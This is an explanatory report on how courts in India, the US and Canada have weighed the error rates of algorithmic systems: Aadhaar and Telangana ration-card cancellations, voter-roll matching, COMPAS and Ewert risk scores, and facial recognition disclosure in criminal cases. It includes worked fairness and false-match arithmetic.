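- In the Hyderabad survey, authentication problems had excluded 10% of households, which is about eight families.
- In a study of 100 pensioners in Ranchi district, Jharkhand, 16 weren't receiving their pensions because of Aadhaar-related problems.
- Andhra Pradesh commissioned a study after 22% of beneficiaries failed to collect their rations in May 2015. It covered five shops, and Chandrachud reports that half the beneficiaries in those areas couldn't get their grain because of glitches, mismatches and lack of training.

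The figure of one half for Andhra Pradesh may apply to a smaller group than he implies. The study's title refers to "left over beneficiaries", which suggests that it covered only people who hadn't collected their rations. If so, the problems affected about half of 22%, or 11% of all beneficiaries, and the three studies would give rates of roughly 10% to 16%. The studies were tiny, and the researchers may have chosen places with unusually bad problems, so this range isn't a national estimate. It is still at least 40 times the figure the majority used.

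A standard of zero failures is more reasonably read to mean that no failure may end in a denied benefit, and Sikri agreed with that. Taken literally, it would rule out any way of checking identity. Paper documents excluded people too, and in 2009 a government finance commission blamed part of the exclusion from welfare on poor people's difficulty in proving who they were. The two judges differed over who should carry the risk until the fallback worked. Sikri left it with the claimants, relying on the government's sincerity, while Chandrachud wanted the state to prove that the benefits reached people.

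### Telangana's cancelled cards

From 2016, Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards (press reports also give 2 million and 2.1 million) without first hearing the cardholders. Officials relied on Samagra Vedika, which combines government records into a profile of each resident. The company Posidex Technologies ran it for the state. The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports that an algorithm applied 17 parameters. Such software can wrongly attach one person's car or land to a poorer person with a similar name.

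S. Q. Masood, the Hyderabad activist who also challenged police facial recognition, took the cancellations to court. The Telangana High Court dismissed his case because the Covid lockdown had ended. On 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) called that order cryptic and directed the state to conduct a field verification of every cancelled card, with officials checking each household. The judges' main objection was that the state had cancelled cards before verifying them, as *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports. They told the state that this was "not a luxury litigation" for people living on rations.

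The judges didn't need an error rate to reach that conclusion, because the state had acted in the wrong order. If a card is cancelled by mistake, a family's food stops at once, whereas if a fake card stays active for a few more weeks, the state loses some grain.

The full results of the re-check do not seem to be public. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead* reports that at least five women also went to the High Court, which found in November 2023 that two of them were entitled to food, but those two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Parasa, a fact-checker at the company Logically, cites a newspaper report that the verification found around 983 cards, and puts the number deleted in Medchal district at 95,040. If the 983 were wrongly cancelled cards in that district, they would be about 1% of its deletions, though the share among the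 cards that officials re-checked could be much higher.

By January 2024 Telangana was using the same technology to decide who should get new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). UNI's *Telangana Minister directs officials to deactivate fraudulent ration cards* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a state minister told district officials to make physical verification of ration cards a top priority.

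### What a re-check can measure

A vendor would normally test how often its software links the right records, whereas a field visit checks whether the household was entitled to its card. A household can be entitled even when the software correctly links it to a record that suggests otherwise. For example, a man may own the car in the database, but it could be the old taxi he drives for a living.

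A system's overall accuracy and the share of its cancellations that are wrong have different denominators. Suppose a state screens 10 million households, of which 1 million are ineligible. The software flags 90% of the ineligible households and 5% of the eligible ones. It classifies 94.5% of households correctly, and a vendor could advertise that figure. But the state would cancel 900,000 cards correctly and 450,000 wrongly, so a third of its cancellations would be mistakes. Re-checking the cancelled cards would measure that share directly, without anyone needing to know how many households were ineligible overall.

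Officials who re-check only the cancelled households learn nothing about ineligible people whom the software missed. Some families will have moved, died or become richer in the six years since the first cancellations, which makes it harder to tell whether they were eligible at the time. The department that cancelled the cards also judges whether the cancellations were correct.

Visiting 1.9 million homes takes years, but the court could have estimated the share of cards cancelled by mistake to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 2,000. The judges would have known within weeks whether the mistakes affected a few households or hundreds of thousands, though each family would still have needed its own check to get its card back.

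The central Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution told Parliament that it held no data on ration cards cancelled because of e-KYC, the electronic identity check that states now run on cardholders. The ministry's figures for Punjab show that 2.1 million of 15.2 million beneficiaries (14%) hadn't completed the check, but don't separate people whose fingerprints failed from people who never turned up.

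### Voter rolls in 2026

Since then, the Supreme Court has come closest to examining error figures for record matching in a dispute over voters. The Election Commission has been revising the electoral rolls state by state, and in West Bengal it flagged people whose records showed a "logical discrepancy". Krishnan, in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*, describes a politician's son who came under scrutiny because his surname appears as both Banerjee and Bandopadhyay, its English and Bengali forms. A retired High Court judge was marked "not found" after submitting his documents twice.

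Appeal tribunals now hear the complaints, and in August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to provide data on their decisions. Chatterjee reports in *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* that by 7 August the tribunals had decided about 2% of 3.8 million appeals, or roughly 75,000, and had restored 91% of the names in those cases.

A 91% success rate would be alarming if it applied to everyone who appealed after losing their vote, but the court heard conflicting counts of these people. In August, lawyers said four-fifths of the appeals came from people trying to get someone else removed (Jain, 2026, *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion*), which leaves about 760,000 from excluded voters. In September, the Commission put the number at 2.2 million (Jain, 2026, *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*). If 91% of these appeals succeeded,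 the tribunals would restore about 700,000 people on the first count and 2 million on the second. The success rate may not hold, though, because the cases decided so far may have been the easiest.

On 28 October the judges said they had allowed the discrepancy check in West Bengal only as an interim measure and hadn't ruled on whether it was lawful. On 23 November they told the tribunals to hear deleted voters' appeals first (Bakshi 2026, *Defer Appeals Against Inclusions, Prioritise Appeals Filed By Deleted Voters*). That should at least produce a larger and less ambiguous sample.

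The Bombay High Court's Goa bench ruled on a voter registration case without any accuracy figures. A family had applied to change their address on the electoral roll, but the Election Commission's software, ERONET, rejected the form and forced them to register as new voters. According to Mishra (2026), in *Software cannot override law in voter deletion*, the judges held that administrative software can't override a statute. An error rate would have added nothing, because the software was working as designed.

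Some people removed from West Bengal's voter rolls say they have also lost their subsidised rations. The Supreme Court told them to take that complaint to the Calcutta High Court, according to Roy's *Supreme Court asks ECI for data on appeals decided by appellate tribunals*.

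## Risk scores for offenders: Loomis in Wisconsin and Ewert in Canada

A prediction that someone will commit another crime is harder to check than a decision to cancel a ration card, which officials can check by visiting the family. Researchers have to wait a year or two and then look for new arrests. If a judge imprisons the person because of the prediction, researchers may never learn whether it was right.

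Judges, probation officers and prison services in North America predict offenders' risk, usually with a score based on things like age and criminal record. Two supreme courts have considered what anyone must know about a score's accuracy before using it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use a score with a secret formula at sentencing, as long as it came with written warnings. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken the law by using tools without finding out whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

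### The score in Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Officials prepared a report for the sentencing judge and attached Loomis's results from COMPAS, a risk assessment made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses an interview and the person's criminal file to give three scores from 1 to 10, one of them for violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

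The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement. The report included a caution that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

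Loomis argued that defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld his sentence.

### Studies from other states

The judges had several studies of COMPAS, none of them from Wisconsin.

| Study | Result, as the judges reported it |
| --- | --- |
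| California, 2007 | no sound evidence that COMPAS predicts reoffending |
| California, 2010 | 0.70 for general reoffending, the conventional standard; the violence score fell short of it |
| New York, 2012 | "satisfactory predictive accuracy", or 71% |
| A 2014 summary for state courts | moderate, with results from 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Florida, 2016 | Black defendants far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated higher risk |

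The decimals appear to be a measure called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The New York figure of 71% is probably the same measure, although one of the judges called it accuracy.

An AUC shows how well a tool ranks people. The judgment doesn't say how many people with scores like Loomis's go on to reoffend, which a sentencing judge needs to know. The judges said they weren't in a position to assess the science. Because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, they also declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass the test for expert evidence at trial, in which a technique's known error rate can count.

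Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 but four years later had not completed a study of its own offenders. A local study matters because a high score is more often wrong in Wisconsin if fewer people reoffend there than in the national sample the scores are based on.

### What secrecy hid

Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs each factor. Although the judges pointed out that Loomis could still check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests, he couldn't check how COMPAS used them. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing court didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

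Loomis said COMPAS treated sex as a risk factor in itself, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The judges accepted either use, reasoning that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the lawyers had few answers when the judges asked how COMPAS worked. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, but it had refused, without giving a reason, Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's accuracy.

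Wisconsin could have calculated the tool's error rate even though the formula was secret, because it had the scores and the later arrest records. As with the police software in Bridges, counting the tool's mistakes doesn't require seeing inside it. Secrecy mainly hurts an individual defendant, who can't show that the formula gave too much weight to something in his own past.

### Five warnings

The judges ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score must include these warnings:

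- Northpointe has used its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring the tool and adjusting it as populations change.
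- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

None of the warnings includes a number, so a judge learns that there are doubts about the score but can't tell whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. The warning about groups also applies to every estimate of probability, including a doctor's prognosis. Stating what share of the group reoffended would help more.

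The judges also limited how courts may use the score. A sentencing court may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set conditions of supervision, and to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community. It may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. For a defendant facing either probation or prison, as Loomis was, deciding whether he can safely stay in the community is hard to distinguish from deciding whether to imprison him. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

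Loomis lost largely because Judge Horne said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. On that reasoning, the score's accuracy hardly mattered to the outcome. It would matter if a judge admitted that the score had changed the sentence, but few judges are likely to say so.

### ProPublica's count

The Florida study in the table, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, came out after the oral argument and seven weeks before the judgment, so the lawyers couldn't have debated it in court. The reporters obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. They counted a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

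| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who weren't rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

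Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. The last row of the table roughly supports this, since Black and white defendants with higher scores were about equally likely to be rearrested.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do so, and it misses 35% of the people who reoffend.

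In the first group, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, and the tool flags 325 of them. If those correct flags are 60% of all flags, the tool must also wrongly flag about 217 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%.

In the second group, 30% reoffend. The tool flags 195 of those 300 people and wrongly flags 130 of the 700 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 19%.

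The tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet its false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first. The same steps work for any numbers. With base rate p, precision PPV, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend, 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. ProPublica's figures necessarily fit the formula, which gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.449 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

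*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that if two groups have different base rates and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal unless the tool's flags are always correct. If Northpointe had equalised the false positive rates and kept precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Northpointe could instead have set a different cut-off for each race and let precision differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. Cut-offs that depend on race would probably face a constitutional challenge in an American court.

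The difference in base rates accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of the gap in false positive rates. If Black defendants had had the white base rate, with their own precision and false negative rate, their false positive rate would have been about 27% rather than 45%. The reverse calculation, which gives white defendants the Black base rate, shows a slightly smaller effect. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the formula itself treats Black defendants unfairly.

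If judges gave a harsher penalty to everyone with a medium or high score, then among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would get it 1.9 times as often as white defendants. Longer criminal records would explain some of this gap, but Chouldechova found that a gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, prior arrests and the seriousness of the charge.

As with face-matching alerts, precision matters more to a judge considering one defendant's score, while the false positive rate matters more to a legislature or court deciding whether to use the tool.

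### 998 people too many

Most researchers used ProPublica's data unchanged, but it contained a mistake. The records ended in spring 2016, so they covered less than two years for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed the people in this group who hadn't been rearrested but kept 998 who had.

Without the 998, the base rate falls from 45% to 36%, and precision falls from 61% to 52% (55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants). The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who weren't rearrested, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and Northpointe's claim of equal precision becomes a little weaker. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply without noticing the error.

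Nearly half of the people with a medium or high COMPAS score weren't rearrested within two years. In the corrected data, COMPAS's predictions are correct for 65.8% of defendants, while predicting that nobody would be rearrested would be correct for 63.8%.

The violence score did much worse. ProPublica found that only 20% of the score's predictions of violent reoffending came true, and Barenstein says the violence data has the same flaw, so the real figure was presumably lower. The prosecutor in Loomis's case had told the judge that COMPAS showed a high risk of violence. These figures are for Florida and combine medium and high scores, so they don't give Loomis's risk, but they suggest what the missing Wisconsin study might have shown.

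### Rearrest and reoffending

All of these error rates count a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" probably did reoffend without being caught. Some people counted as reoffending may have been arrested for something they didn't do.

This distorts the comparison between races if the police are more likely to catch reoffenders of one race than the other. Suppose that 60% of both groups reoffend, and that the police arrest 72% of the Black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would then be 43% and 30%, as in Barenstein's corrected data, and policing would explain the whole difference. The scores would also be harsher on Black defendants than Northpointe's figures suggest, because a white defendant with the same chance of rearrest as a Black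 defendant would be more likely to reoffend.

Nobody knows how closely arrests match actual offending. A common response is to count only arrests for violent crime, on the view that they depend less on where the police patrol. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) challenges that view with evidence that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race.

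*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and calls arrest a biased and therefore flawed measure. It estimates that rearrest rates for otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data differ by 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. If those are percentage points, the estimate is about as large as the entire gap in the data, or larger. However, the difference could also come from factors that the dataset doesn't record, and the paper treats the link to biased arrests as likely rather than proven.

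### Ewert's five tools

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. When the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, he had spent more than 30 years in medium and maximum security. The Correctional Service of Canada used risk assessment tools when it decided on his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole. He challenged five of these tools, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist and four that assess the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

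Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people. He couldn't say whether the difference was tolerably small or profound, because nobody had done the necessary analyses. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist did predict reoffending by Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid, but the trial judge preferred Hart's evidence.

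The most damaging evidence came from the prison service's former head of research. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 but had not researched whether these tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. Such research seemed possible, since the service had tested other tools in this way and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

No one gave the judges an error rate, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to produce false results. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. Ewert therefore had to show only that it hadn't taken those steps. (British judges later applied similar reasoning to the police in Bridges.)

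The government had argued that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate and can only predict well or badly. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, replied that in that case the service must take steps to rely on scores that predict well. He added that a tool that doesn't work for Indigenous people might also underestimate their risk, which would endanger the public. The two dissenting judges thought the law required the service only to keep accurate records, so it had to record a test score correctly but didn't have to research the test.

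Ewert's constitutional claims failed for lack of figures. To show that the service had acted arbitrarily, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk, but Hart had accepted that the bias might be small. His discrimination claim failed because no evidence showed that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners.

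### Testing a tool on one group

The Supreme Court of Canada said that to keep using the tools, the service must at least research whether, and how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The judges didn't specify a method, and different methods could give different answers.

In the Florida data, ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked people almost equally well within each race, scoring 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants on a measure similar to the AUC. A study that reported only this measure would have missed the difference in false positive rates, which were 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for Black defendants. A tool can also rank Indigenous prisoners correctly and still overstate the risk for every one of them. To detect that, researchers have to compare the predicted risk at each score with the share of Indigenous prisoners at that score who reoffended.

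Studies of a tool's accuracy also need enough people. If a tool flags 100 Indigenous prisoners and 60 reoffend, its precision could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. Narrowing that range to between 57% and 63% takes about 1,000 flagged people, whom researchers must then follow for years after release. The trial judge accepted that such research would be challenging but found it feasible.

### A declaration, and what followed

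Ewert got a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The declaration didn't cancel any decision about him, and he would have to challenge each one separately. The trial judge had temporarily barred the service from using the tools' results on him and planned a longer ban, also covering other Indigenous prisoners, until a study confirmed that the tools were reliable. The Supreme Court didn't restore that order or send the case back for a hearing on remedies. Its ruling came 18 years after his first complaint and left him free to seek further remedies in new proceedings.

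The declaration set no deadline for the research and didn't require the service to report its results to a court. According to the court staff's plain-language summary, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), prison authorities must show that such tools are effective. The judgment itself requires only research, and depending on the findings, the next step could be to drop a tool, modify it or add qualifications to its results.

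Four years later, Canada's Auditor General reported that the service was still placing disproportionate numbers of new Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security. It classified new prisoners with a different score, the Custody Rating Scale, which staff often overrode. Ewert hadn't challenged that scale, so better validation of the five tools he did challenge wouldn't have solved the problem.

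### Where the courts stand

As of 2026, Loomis and Ewert are still the leading rulings on these scores in their countries. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts. Indiana's supreme court had encouraged judges to use similar tools in 2010. By the time of Loomis, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, and Washington State required them to do so if one was available.

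Canadian prisoners can rely on a statute that requires the prison service to check its information, whereas Loomis had to argue from a general constitutional right to accurate information. He didn't argue that the tool's use of sex denied him equal protection of the law, so the Wisconsin judges left that question open.

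## Facial recognition in US prosecutions: what the defence may see

Many American defendants never learn that the police got their name from face recognition software. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors must hand over evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Courts disagree about whether this rule covers face recognition searches.

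### From a photograph to a suspect

A police search starts with a picture of an unknown person (the probe), often a still from CCTV. Officers may edit it first. Goldberg (2021) reports in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* that some agencies have let officers replace facial features with ones from stock photographs. The software compares the probe with every face in a database and returns the highest-scoring ones as a ranked candidate list. An analyst reviews the list and may send one name to the detectives, who typically put that person's photograph among five others and show them to a witness.

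An FBI system that serves outside agencies returns between two and 50 candidates per search. A New York police sergeant spoke of "several hundred" candidates, according to a defence motion published by NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association.

Live cameras raise no alert for most passers-by because their scores fall below the threshold. In an investigative search, the police may set the threshold very low to ensure a full list of candidates. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software then returns the people who look most like him. The larger the database, the closer the resemblance is likely to be.

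The FBI reported in 2016 that its system included the right person in a list of 50 86% of the time. Goldberg concludes that one search in seven returned 50 innocent people. The share in practice is probably higher, because such a test has to use people who are in the database. If only half the people the police look for are in it, 57% of the lists contain only innocent people.

The witness is a weaker check than it seems. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time and an ordinary innocent suspect one time in ten. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by five. But software that has searched millions of faces finds innocent people who resemble the culprit, and a witness might pick one of those three times in ten. The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.7. A suspect with a 50% chance of being the culprit before the witness's choice would have an 83% chance afterwards in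 the first case and 63% in the second. (These rates are invented, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt.)

### Thirteen items in Arteaga

In November 2019 a man pistol-whipped an employee at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and stole $8,950. A state analyst ran a facial recognition search on a still from the footage, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police, where a detective chose his own still and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee hesitated for over two minutes before picking Arteaga from a set of photographs. The manager, who hadn't been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the robber earlier, also picked him.

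Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. The prosecutors supplied two, and the trial judge refused the rest because the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the robber's. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered the prosecutors to provide the other 11. The last column of the table gives the position after the state's Supreme Court considered the same list three years later in *Miles*, a murder case.

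| | Item | *Arteaga*, 2023 | *Miles*, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Software's name, maker, version and year | ordered | yes |
| 2 | Source code | ordered | only if the defence shows a particular need |
| 3 | Facial measurements used and their weights | ordered | same as source code, if proprietary |
| 4 | Error rates, how they were calculated, and whether from tests or real use | ordered | key performance metrics, including public documents on error rates |
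| 5 | Results in NIST's tests | ordered | yes |
| 6 | Original probe photograph | ordered | yes |
| 7 | Edited copies and a list of the edits | ordered | yes |
| 8 | Matched photograph with its score or rank | already supplied | partly supplied |
| 9 | Meaning and scale of the scores | ordered | yes |
| 10 | Candidate list, up to 20 names, with scores | already supplied | partly supplied |
| 11 | Database: size, sources, retention, removal, access, upkeep and privacy policy | ordered | database information, in general terms |
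| 12 | Analyst's report and notes | ordered | yes |
| 13 | Analyst's name, training and qualifications | ordered | yes |

The appeal judges thought the software's reliability mattered even though the jury would hear only from the two witnesses. If the software had picked the wrong man, the photographs would "leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". The search might also show that the police had investigated carelessly, and the other candidates it returned might include the real robber. When the prosecutors objected that the material was only potentially helpful to Arteaga, the judges replied that nobody could know whether it would help him without seeing it.

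The judges also rejected the suggestion that Arteaga should subpoena the New York police himself. The police had run the search at the prosecution's request, so they were part of the prosecution team.

But the judges let the two identifications stand. They held that the reason a suspect appears among the photographs has no bearing on whether the line-up was fair. The reason does affect how much weight a witness's choice deserves, as the calculation above shows, and the defence could still have argued that to a jury.

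After the ruling, prosecutors said they couldn't provide details of the search, largely because it had taken place in another state. Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to comply and were telling defence lawyers to issue their own subpoenas. The ruling did help some defendants. Arteaga remembers a stranger, who was going home, hugging him in a courthouse cell and thanking him.

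### One star in Lynch

Willie Lynch had much less information for his defence. In 2015 undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight, and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. An analyst searched the county's arrest photographs for a match to the blurred, angled picture and sent the officers only Lynch's picture and criminal record.

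The software rated its candidates in stars. Criminal Legal News reports that Lynch had one star, the others had none, and the analyst didn't know how many stars were possible. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, she also said she didn't understand how the algorithm worked. Item 9 on Arteaga's list, the scale of the scores, would have shown whether one star was the highest possible rating or a low one.

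The prosecutors never gave Lynch the photographs of the other candidates from the facial recognition search. At trial the officers testified that they recognised him, and the jury convicted him. He was sentenced to eight years. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that Lynch hadn't shown a reasonable probability of a different verdict because he couldn't show that the other candidates looked like him. He couldn't show this because the state had their photographs. The Florida Supreme Court then declined to hear the case for lack of jurisdiction.

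The other people on the list might have looked nothing like Midnight, and then disclosure would have hurt Lynch. A judge could have checked this in a few minutes by looking at the photographs in private.

### "Only an investigative lead"

Prosecutors usually argue that a match is a lead, like a tip from the public. They say the software's error rate is irrelevant because the police check the match, witnesses identify the suspect, and the jury never hears about the software. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the evidence prosecutors would have without the search.

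In the Michigan case of Quay Clark, the trial judge found that the prosecution's failure to hand over material on how surveillance technology might have led police to him was not a *Brady* violation, and told the jury to disregard any reference to facial recognition. In *People of Michigan v. Quay Seth Clark* (2025), the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected as speculation his complaint that his lawyer should have investigated further. Clark had admitted the shooting to the police, so a bad match could hardly have changed the verdict. The same reasoning would be much harder to defend in a case that rested on one hesitant witness.

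Craig Johnson's case in Maryland was closer to that. A man robbed a phone shop, and a face search of the security footage gave police Johnson's name, which led them to watch his house, search it and arrest him. The victim identified him only in court, a year later. Prosecutors first disclosed the face search eight days before the trial. They had only a three-page email with one name and couldn't identify the software. Johnson declined a postponement, having already spent a year in jail, and a jury convicted him.

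In *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, Nazarian (2025) reversed the conviction on behalf of a three-judge panel. He called the search the source "of everything that flowed from it", so it didn't matter that prosecutors had kept the search out of the trial. A postponement would have been pointless because the state had nothing more to disclose. Nazarian also worried that AI might hallucinate evidence, but a face search returns real people, so the danger here is more that it returns the wrong one. The email didn't show whether the software had returned a single face above a strict threshold or an analyst had picked Johnson from a long list, which would be weaker evidence.

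The ruling isn't binding precedent, but a Maryland statute in force since October 2024 requires prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition, the systems and databases, and the results that led to further investigation. The statute doesn't mention error rates. It also doesn't seem to cover candidates whom nobody investigated, the ones Lynch wanted to see.

The New Jersey Supreme Court addressed the argument about leads in June 2026, in the prosecution of Tybear Miles for a 2021 murder in Jersey City. An informant had recognised a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and supplied his Instagram username. Police ran a facial recognition search on the profile picture, and their report recorded a "positive match" for Miles. One of two searches ranked him eighth out of ten, and the other returned five different pictures of him as its top five results.

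Prosecutors argued that the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. Writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) still required them to disclose which tools they had used and how. He added that in most cases a fair trial will require at least this basic information. Even the state's Attorney General had conceded that disclosing the probe image, the matches and the context was prudent. But Fasciale refused to treat Arteaga's 13 items as a checklist for every case. Miles had produced no expert evidence on the software, and his lawyer admitted not knowing whether the source code would help.

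This seems a sensible limit. As with COMPAS, measuring the errors doesn't require the source code. The match may have mattered less than the judges implied, though. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in footage from before the shooting, so the question was whether he fired the gun, which a face search could not show.

Other courts have ruled both ways. A New York City judge dismissed a case in June 2025 partly because the authorities had used facial recognition without authorisation and hadn't properly pursued and disclosed records, according to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, recounts that a Brooklyn court had earlier limited disclosure to the matches themselves and that a Minnesota judge excluded facial recognition results altogether.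 In a 2019 case about a stolen pair of socks, prosecutors refused to give details of the search, claiming they were trade secrets.

### What NIST's figures can tell a defendant

A defendant who learns the name and version of the software can look for it in NIST's continuing evaluations, which report results for each algorithm that developers submit. With good portrait photographs and a database of 12 million people, the best algorithms in NIST's 2018 report failed to find a person who was on file in under 0.2% of searches. The leading products have improved since then.

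False matches depend much more on the size of the database. Item 4 on Arteaga's list asked for the false match rate, which counts errors per pair of faces. The table uses NIST's formula to turn it into a rate per search for someone who isn't in the database:

| People in the database | Returns somebody, at 1 false match per million pairs | Returns somebody, at 1 per 100,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
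| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | 100% |

The last column could describe the same software on a different group of people. NIST's 2019 study found that for many algorithms the false match rate was between 10 and 100 times higher for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. In searches of a database, Black women had the highest false positive rates, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. (The table is simplified, because a real database mixes groups and people mostly resemble others of their own sex, age and ethnicity.)

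These figures may not apply to the search that led to an arrest. A blurred still is much harder to match than a portrait, and an edited one is even harder. The police department may also run an older version of the algorithm. If the department uses no threshold, the false match rate does not apply, because that rate is defined at a particular threshold.

The analyst may matter most. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target in candidate lists drawn from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used such a system every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2025) submitted this study to the court in Miles. If police analysts perform similarly,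 a 0.2% error rate for the software is very little evidence of how accurate the whole procedure is. Items 12 and 13, the analyst's notes and training, may be more useful to a defendant than the source code.

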